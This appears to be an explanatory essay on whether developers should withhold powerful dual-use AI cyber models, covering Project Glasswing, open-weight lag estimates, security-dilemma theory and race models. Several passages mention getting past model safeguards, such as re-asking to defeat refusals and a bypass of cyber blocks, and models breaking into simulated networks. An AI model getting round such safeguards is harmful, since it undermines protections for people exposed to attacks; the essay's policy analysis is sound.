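# Keeping Powerful Dual-Use AI Private and What It Does to International Cooperation

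## What withholding a dual-use capability means

A dual-use capability can be used for attack as well as for protective or civilian purposes. Skill at finding software flaws is an example, since anyone who knows of a flaw can repair it or use it to break in. A company or state that develops such a capability before anyone else has to decide whether to share it. Withholding means keeping it from others, by whatever method. That may protect everyone for a time, or it may frighten rivals, alienate allies and leave a small group with a great deal of control.

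On 7 April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced that its unreleased language model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model off the market but gave it to eleven partner organisations, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could make repairs before attackers had comparable tools (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and gave the new capability as one more reason why "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Anthropic thus presented the model both as a contribution to common security and as part of one bloc's advantage, and governments outside that bloc have to decide which description to plan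 for.

### Why the capability does not reveal the purpose

Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to break into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws. They tested it and the company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, on roughly 7,000 entry points into software repositories. Opus 4.6 caused a single crash at the third tier of a severity scale, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, which is the fifth tier.

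A developer cannot easily release a model's defensive capabilities while withholding its offensive ones, because defenders want both. They attack their own systems, with permission, to learn which flaws matter, and Anthropic expected its partners to use the model for such penetration testing. Yet *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this same skill, turning flaws into working attacks and chaining those together, as a primary reason for the restricted release.

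At the disarmament talks between the world wars, diplomats disagreed over whether weapons could be divided into offensive and defensive ones. As the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) recounts in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga held that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British Foreign Secretary answered that some cases are clear even if the dividing line is not. Jervis largely agrees with the British answer and proposes a test, under which a purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but cannot enter his territory. Forts and software patches pass this test, but a model that writes both patches and exploits on request does not. Its protective purpose depends on controls outside the model, such as the list of approved users, the safeguards and the instructions. The holder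 can change all of these later, and outsiders see only some of them.

### Four ways of withholding

How much outsiders can see depends on how a capability is withheld. If its holder conceals it, they have indirect evidence at most. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), lists energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers' activity as signs that would reveal a secret project, and judges such a project unlikely to stay secret. This argument applies only partly to a capability like Mythos Preview's. If a model becomes skilled at attack as a by-product of general training, power consumption and chip deliveries may show that somebody is training a large model, but they reveal little about what it can do. People are probably more likely to give the capability away. Word of the model leaked in March 2026, according to LLMBase's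 *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium*, and many partners had already been using it for several weeks when Anthropic announced it.

Under restricted access, the holder admits that the capability exists but lets only approved users have it. Outsiders then depend on what the holder and the approved users choose to publish, which was a good deal in the case of Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports a 244-page model card (the developer's own account of a model's abilities and risks), the first that Anthropic had issued for a model it was not selling. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a step up over earlier models. Sceptics still accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and pointed out that a competing model,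 GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had been released without a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* tried to settle the matter from the public evidence its staff could find. If a research group in a friendly country had to rely on public evidence, a rival's intelligence service is likely to be left with a wide range of estimates, and a cautious service will plan for the upper end.

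Delay is different because the developer intends to release the capability. A developer that announces a delay tells outsiders roughly what is coming. If it says nothing, outsiders can't distinguish the delay from concealment until the day of release. The deployment lag is the time between a developer having a capability and rivals being able to observe it, and it matters even if nobody intends any harm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress can outrun safety, and finds that a fixed lag makes it harder for them to sustain pacing, which means holding development to the speed at which safety work advances.

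A government can also try to stop a rival from building a capability at all by denying it inputs, for example by barring the sale of advanced chips. Outsiders can usually see this more easily than any other form of withholding, because sellers must know the rule to obey it and the rival notices the missing chips. But outsiders learn almost nothing from it about what the denying state has built for itself.

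Real policies combine these approaches. Anthropic first kept Mythos Preview unannounced, then restricted access to it and made wider release of models in its class conditional on better safeguards. In October 2026, it opened three access tiers, which also cover newer models, to qualifying security professionals.

### Three kinds of cooperation

"International cooperation" covers several things that withholding need not affect in the same way. One is restraint between rivals, in which each holds back from building or using something because the other does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that could both gain from such restraint although neither would hold back alone. In its simulation, a 12-month pause by both lowers the probability of a global catastrophe to 27%, against 80% when both race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone does nearly as well, at 29%, but the leader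 cannot extend it without letting the follower overtake. Two countries pausing together can continue to 24 months, which lowers the probability to 7%. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and on one most of all. If the follower's own dangerous period still has to run its course after the leader's has ended, the probability with a joint 24-month pause is 79%.

Joint defence among allies requires friendly states to share tools, warnings and repairs. Restricted access can serve this well if the allies are given access. Shared rules or benefits extend further, to states that have no such capability and may never build one. They include common standards for reporting flaws and some claim on the protection that the capability makes possible. Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations might eventually be the best place for this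 kind of work.

Giving a model only to allied defenders strengthens joint defence, but it may also lead a rival to think that a bloc is arming. Exclusion does not always cause resentment. Simon Willison, a programmer who was not among the trusted partners, wrote that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off" because he found the security risks credible. Programmers like him also stand to benefit when the software they use is repaired. A rival government benefits from those repairs too, but it has to consider what else the model's holder might do with it in the meantime.

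### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call that worry the security dilemma. In Jervis's formulation, many of the means by which a state tries to increase its own security decrease the security of others. A householder who puts bars on the windows threatens nobody, but Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that strong also threatened every state with a coast, trade or colonies to lose, whatever Britain intended.

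The dilemma gets worse when a state does not notice it. Jervis quotes the 1949 US Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson and a senator agreed that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the alliance. A state that thinks its peaceful purpose is obvious will take an objection as proof of the objector's bad intent. A developer or government convinced that its restricted release is defensive could easily make the same mistake about a foreign protest. Jervis also describes the opposite error, which British leaders made in the 1930s when they treated Germany as an insecure neighbour with limited grievances and tried not to provoke it, although it was an aggressor. Some actors should not have the capability, and their complaints are poor evidence against withholding it.

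The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether an onlooker can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Jervis calls the combination of offensive advantage and indistinguishable postures "doubly dangerous". If defence has the advantage, states may all be able to feel reasonably safe at once, even though their postures look alike. An onlooker cannot tell whether a model that finds and exploits software flaws is meant for attack or defence, so a lot depends on whether defenders can repair software faster than attackers can use the flaws such models find.

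### Restraint and defection in two tables

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, gives a compact way of saying when restraint holds up. Take two states, A and B, that each choose between restraint and pressing ahead. Game theorists call the choices cooperation and defection. In each cell below, A's payoff comes before B's, and 4 is the best result and 1 the worst. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma:

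| | B restrains | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A presses ahead** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by pressing ahead and 3 by restraining. If B presses ahead, A gets 2 by pressing ahead and 1 by restraining. A therefore does better by pressing ahead whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both press ahead and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes as one where no player would have done better by changing only their own move. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium here, because either side could do better by pressing ahead. In a military example from *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a defence minister weighs limits on autonomous weapons, and the worst case is that his side keeps to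 them while the rivals "quietly accelerate".

Now let the two highest payoffs change places, so that each side likes mutual restraint better than getting ahead alone. The game becomes a stag hunt, also known as a trust dilemma or assurance game:

| | B restrains | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A presses ahead** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag, but if one runs after a passing hare, the others go hungry. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both sides show restraint and one in which both press ahead. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), players in a stag hunt defect out of fear, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also defect out of greed. The stag hunt is therefore easier to solve, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*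 (2019) points out that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma will also solve the stag hunt.

Scholars disagree about whether the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt better fits AI. *The Manhattan Trap* argues for the stag hunt in the case of superintelligence, because a race there risks war and loss of control for everyone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that the answer depends on the size of the lead, the value of winning and the cost of disaster. In their model, two nearly equal states are the most likely to get stuck in a race. When Cobben and colleagues had a language model match 604 strategic AI risks to six standard games, it matched each risk to about three games on average, though its instructions encouraged multiple matches. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* goes further, arguing that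 both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the problem. Jervis's own partial answer is that states deal with each other repeatedly, and that a prisoner's dilemma repeated without a known end comes to resemble a stag hunt. The case for the stag hunt looks weaker for tools that break into software than for superintelligence, because much of the harm falls on the victim and getting ahead alone therefore remains more attractive.

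Even where the stag hunt does apply, a suspected secret lead can undo restraint. If we treat the payoffs as amounts and let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining, then restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and pressing ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 0.5, which is the minimum trust A needs to restrain. If A starts at *p* = 0.7, restraint is worth 3.1 and pressing ahead is worth 2.7, so A restrains.

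Then A comes to believe that B may have built something powerful in secret. This is evidence that B has not been holding back, so *p* drops. If it drops to 0.4, restraint is worth 2.2 and pressing ahead 2.4, so A defects. The belief can also change the payoffs, because restraining alone is worse against a rival who is already ahead. If that payoff falls from 1 to −2, the trust A needs rises to 0.8, and A defects even at the old 0.7. In both cases, A still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. If the supposed lead is too long to close, however, racing loses value as well. If the payoff from mutual racing also falls by three points, the threshold returns to 0.5.

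*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example with the same logic. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build, but it would wait if it put the chance of China building one at 5%.

The suspicion need not be true to cause conflict. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses how conflict can arise from uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities and about what each side believes the other believes. If B has no secret lead but expects A to suspect one, B trusts A's restraint less and has reason to press ahead first, which A will take as confirmation. Jervis thought inspection could help states in this position by relieving immediate worries and giving warning of later dangers.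 A holder can let an outside examiner in if it only restricts access to a capability, but not if it conceals the capability.

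## Withholding to give defenders a head start

The protective argument for withholding a flaw-finding model is that defenders who have it some months before attackers do can spend that time removing flaws the attackers would have found. Once a program's maintainers repair a flaw, attackers cannot use it on any machine that has installed the update, however good their tools are.

The argument for withholding has four premises: that the capability favours whoever has it first, that defenders can make repairs before attackers have an equal tool, that the developer can keep the tool from leaking in the meantime, and that the repairs protect people who never had access. Much of the public evidence on all four comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview.

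### Project Glasswing from April to June 2026

The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 50 organisations, including these partners, had access in the first weeks. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

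On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older model Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, most of them at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these by then. They judged 1,587 real, but only 1,094 as serious as the model had rated them.

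On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Ten days later, Anthropic shut off its newest Mythos-class models for all customers in response to a US government order.

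Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, or from partners whose results it chose to publish. Academic researchers could not check them because they had no access to the model, according to The Straits Times' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and why was it blocked?*, and the computer scientist Gang Wang said the model's significance was hard to judge without hands-on testing.

### Whether the capability favours whoever has it first

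The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access, and its tests are the best independent evidence that the model was a real advance. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. The model also succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before.

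These tests measured how well the model attacks and did not check Anthropic's count of flaws. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and AISI warned that the results did not show how such models would perform against defended company systems.

Anthropic was also not far ahead of its nearest competitor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the publicly available model that sceptics had said matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The developer of a commercial model can still monitor and ban users, so the gap between Mythos Preview and models that nobody supervises matters most to the argument for giving defenders a head start.

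Even a clear lead helps defenders only if they get more from the tool than an attacker would. One advantage they have is that a company can give a model its own private source code. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Defenders of open-source software don't have this advantage, because attackers can read the code too.

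Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck makes the sharpest criticism of the programme's results. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. These are about 0.5% of the year's entries, and he found evidence of attackers using only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated.

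The count of 442 is small beside the launch claims, but it leaves out a lot, because companies often repair flaws in their own products without a public notice, and most of the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic reported in May were in partners' software. The low number of attacks is harder to interpret. Defenders may have fixed dangerous flaws in time, or the model may have mostly found flaws nobody wanted to exploit.

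### Whether defenders can repair flaws in time

By 22 May, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low total: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, some patches go uncounted because nobody announces them, and maintainers already had too much work.

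Six months later, the 90-day period explained much less of the gap between findings and fixes. Anthropic's public ledger of 2 November recorded 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September, while the total number of findings had grown by almost 12,000 to 37,966. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger contained 5,276 flaws, of which 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not yet fixed.

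At the end of the month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a higher figure of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. The ledger lists almost the same number of flaws as either received or fixed by maintainers, so the two sources probably describe much the same set of reports but differ over which ones count as repaired. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws by the lower figure and about 12% by the higher one.

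Some of the backlog consists of false reports, which take up time that maintainers could have spent on real ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 25 of 34 reports that Anthropic's scanner had produced. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity.

Organisations that repair their own code have done much better. Business customers used an ordinary commercial model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic says this is largely because a company's staff can change its code directly, while a volunteer has to receive a report, confirm it and find time to write the patch.

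Defenders can also reduce the number of repairs they need. Anthropic later had Claude examine 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach without good reason. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, responded in its next version by putting about 20% of the code out of reach of users who had not logged in. Those users can no longer exploit flaws in that code, including flaws nobody has found yet.

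### How long a head start lasts

Attackers can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the time these models take to catch up with closed ones is a reasonable measure of the defenders' head start. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, covering skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, and on its cyber ranges. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the ranges, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

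AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than tasks. It had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the head start appeared to be shrinking. Built-in safeguards did little to extend it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

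Other estimates fall in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a lag of about 5.7 months in the spring. Barry's later analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. This casts some doubt on whether the gap is steadily closing, although Epoch AI and AISI use different measures.

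Four to seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview falls between early August and early November 2026. Z.ai, a Chinese company, announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. If Barry's lag applies to GLM-5.3, it matched the closed models of January or February, and Mythos Preview was still ahead. AISI had warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

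Tests of other open-weight models don't settle when the defenders' head start ends. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. In November, two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five commercial models at finding planted flaws in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The security vendor A Security ran that test inside its own attack software and included no Anthropic model, so the test can't show whether anyone had caught up with Mythos Preview.

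The developer of an open-weight model can also give defenders a little more time by delaying the release of the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Two weeks is not much time, and users can often remove safeguards once they have the weights.

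Attackers also don't have to wait for an equally capable model. Six engineers at the Israeli company Buzz took three weeks to combine five AI agents into a tool that they say exploits known flaws with 98% success. So although defenders have an estimated four to seven months before a comparable model is available to everyone, some attackers will be dangerous sooner.

### An illustration of coverage and delay

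The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose that critical software contains 1,000 flaws, half of them in programs whose owners have access to the model. Those partners repair 10% of their remaining flaws each week, and everyone else repairs nothing. If *c* is coverage, meaning the share of flaws in partners' software, the number left after *t* weeks is

1,000 × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × 0.9^*t*].

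With *c* at 0.5, about 561 flaws remain after 20 weeks, of which about 61 are in partners' software and 500 are in other people's software, where none have been fixed. Holding the model back for another ten weeks removes only about 40 more. If partners' software had contained 80% of the flaws from the start, about 297 would have remained after 20 weeks.

| Coverage | Length of head start | Flaws remaining |
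|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 weeks | 561 |
| 50% | 30 weeks | 521 |
| 80% from the start | 20 weeks | 297 |
| 50%, rising to 80% after week 20 | 30 weeks | 326 |

The lag estimates suggest a head start of roughly 20 to 30 weeks. In this example, a developer that has already given defenders 20 weeks should focus on bringing in more of them, because even at that late stage, wider coverage is worth far more than ten extra weeks with the original partners. Delay is more valuable early on, when defenders at 50% coverage remove about 326 flaws in the first ten weeks.

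The result depends on how quickly the partners can repair the flaws they find. If they repair 1% a week instead of 10%, about 909 flaws remain after 20 weeks at 50% coverage, and 854 at 80%. Open-source maintainers seem closer to the slower rate. Money and staff for repairs would help them more than a longer delay or a longer list of approved users.

Anthropic can also cover more software without giving anyone access, by scanning other people's code and sending them the results. It did this for open-source projects, but thousands of the reported flaws remain unfixed, which shows that the approach achieves little when recipients cannot keep up with the reports.

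### Whether the developer can keep the tool from leaking

A small group of unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview in the month Anthropic announced it, according to The Straits Times, which cites a person familiar with the matter and documents that Bloomberg saw. The account does not mention theft of the model's weights. The difference matters because a developer can cut off an intruder using its servers but cannot recall a copied model.

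Protecting more software means giving the tool to more organisations, which makes a leak more likely. In another invented example, each organisation has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the tool during the head start. The chance of at least one leak is then about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200. Anthropic makes new partners meet security requirements before they get access, which should lower the risk from each one, but adding partners still adds places where the tool could leak.

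The best-known historical case against secrecy is EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to exploit a flaw in the file-sharing system of Microsoft Windows. The NSA discovered the flaw and kept it secret for its own intelligence work instead of reporting it. The tool remained useful for several years, but then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in April 2017.

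Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue, which the US had kept secret, to spread to around 150 countries. British hospitals, which had no part in the decision to keep it secret, had to turn patients away. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, the NotPetya attack used the same tool against Ukraine and damaged companies across the world. Both governments attributed that attack to the Russian military.

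Project Glasswing withholds the tool but reports the flaws it finds, whereas the NSA withheld the flaw, so nobody could repair it. This is the main reason to expect a better result. The difference shrinks as unrepaired findings accumulate. In early November, Anthropic held about 30,000 findings that it had not listed publicly. Many may be worthless, since it had reviewed only around 6,000 by hand the month before, but anyone who stole the list would know where to look for flaws.

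Keeping a flaw secret is also less effective if other people are likely to find it independently. Anthropic will cut the time it gives vendors to fix serious flaws from 90 days to 30 for reports made from January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* explains that the company is doing this because bugs that one model can find are increasingly likely to turn up in another's results. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which fits this explanation, although some of the increase may simply reflect better record-keeping.

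### Whether the repairs help people without access

A repair to shared software can protect a great many outsiders. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake the website of a bank or an email provider. The maintainers patched it, and users in any country can install such a patch without Anthropic's approval.

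However, a patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. A partner's patch therefore makes customers who update promptly safer, but it may leave those who cannot update, like the victims of WannaCry, in more danger than before.

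People without access thus benefit unevenly. Someone whose browser updates automatically gains from Glasswing even without knowing it exists. A hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff may gain nothing, or may face attackers who have learned from the patch. For such organisations, Anthropic recommends measures that do not depend on any particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full records of network activity.

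### How OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted access to cyber capabilities rather than to the whole model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that in December 2025 the company said it was preparing a trusted-access programme for defenders, after its models' score on hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it planned to sell the model widely but had the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities at first, with wider access to follow through a programme called Daybreak.

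When AISI later tested models with the safeguards behind those refusals switched off, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no planted route for an attacker. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. No security team was responding to the attack, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

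OpenAI's approach lets the public use the model for everything else, so the public loses much less. But every customer can then try to use prompts to get around the model's refusals. Anthropic had this problem with Fable 5, a version of its later model Mythos 5 that it had blocked from cybersecurity work. It believes the US order of June followed the discovery of a way around those blocks. With Mythos Preview, an intruder first had to gain access to an approved account. The April intrusion shows that this is possible, but far fewer people could attempt it.

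The progress from Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2 Astra also limits what a single head start can achieve. Defenders who fix every flaw one model can find are still exposed to those only its successor can find, so they need early access to each new generation. This makes them permanently dependent on whoever grants that access.

### The objection that exclusion disarms defenders

Many security professionals think that restriction hurts the defenders it is supposed to help. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that after the US order of June 2026, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. The letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), objected to a decision to "pull the best capabilities away from defenders without a good reason". According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*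 (2026), the signatories argued that the weakness behind the order also existed in other leading models, so attackers would lose little and defenders a lot.

Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders should assume their adversaries already have frontier models or ones almost as powerful. In his view, access restrictions mainly affect defenders, because attackers don't obey them.

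Defenders shut out by a restriction may also turn to models that nobody supervises. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend its network after first trying American models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes an argument that fits this case: restriction without a supervised alternative moves activity to places where oversight is weaker. Gomes is writing about limits on open-weight models, but defenders who are denied access to a restricted model have the same reason to look elsewhere.

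Supporters of withholding reply that general release would arm attackers at once, while many defenders would need months to put the same tool to use. Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. Defenders outside the programme could still use ordinary commercial models, which find many flaws even if they miss the hardest ones. The open letter was also aimed at a government order that took tools away from defenders who already had them, so someone could sign it and still support a phased release that puts defenders first.

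Which side is right depends mainly on what attackers already have. If they have something equivalent, as Capdevielle assumes, withholding gives defenders no head start and leaves most of them worse equipped. The lag estimates suggest that he was too pessimistic about openly available models in the summer of 2026, although they cannot rule out that a foreign intelligence service had something better. As the lag runs out, his case against keeping defenders waiting becomes stronger. Anthropic accepts much of this. When it announced that it was expanding its programme to about 200 organisations, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

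## How a lead changes the race between rivals

A rival that cannot get a withheld capability from its holder may try to build its own. The head start that gives defenders time for repairs is then also a lead in a race, and the holder has to decide how much of it to give up for safety. In static race models of this decision, each actor chooses once how much safety to trade for speed, and nobody can react afterwards. This leaves out a great deal, but it means the models can be solved exactly, and they show that a race with a long lead can be safer than a close one.

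### How the follower limits the leader's caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that most later ones start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

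A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's project succeeds. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's victory. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity also depends on how much power the technology would give the winner, so a team can have high enmity without hating its rival. Few states would cut corners to get a slightly better fighter jet first, even against a bitter rival.

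Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. So the follower will undercut the leader whenever

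*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The most safety the leader can afford is therefore *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level, winning and losing are both worth 0.2 to the follower, so it has no reason to cut safety further to win. If the leader tried 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the follower and losing only 0.3, so it would prefer to win. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can take complete precautions, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

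| Lead (Δ) | Disaster risk at *e* = 0.25 | at *e* = 0.5 | at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The follower loses in all of these cases and never builds anything, but its willingness to take risks determines how careful the leader can be.

Δ measures a lead against the delay that complete precautions would cause, so a leader with a Δ of 1 can take complete precautions and still keep level with a follower that takes none. If complete precautions would delay a project by a year, a six-month lead is a Δ of 0.5, which is enough for the leader to take them all at an enmity of 0.5. If they would take two years, the same lead is a Δ of only 0.25, and the chance of disaster at that enmity is 50%. Nobody knows how long complete precautions would take for a frontier AI model, so the four to seven months by which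 open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks could be a long lead or a short one. The nearest rival also matters more than the average one, and for Claude Mythos Preview that was probably OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 was not far behind.

Withholding can affect both the lead (Δ) and enmity (*e*). Denying a rival advanced chips should widen the lead, but it may also convince the rival that losing would be intolerable. If a chip ban raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the safety level the leader can maintain drops from 0.4 to 0.33, making the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries or merging projects could reduce enmity. But sharing discoveries could also shorten the lead, so it helps only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead does.

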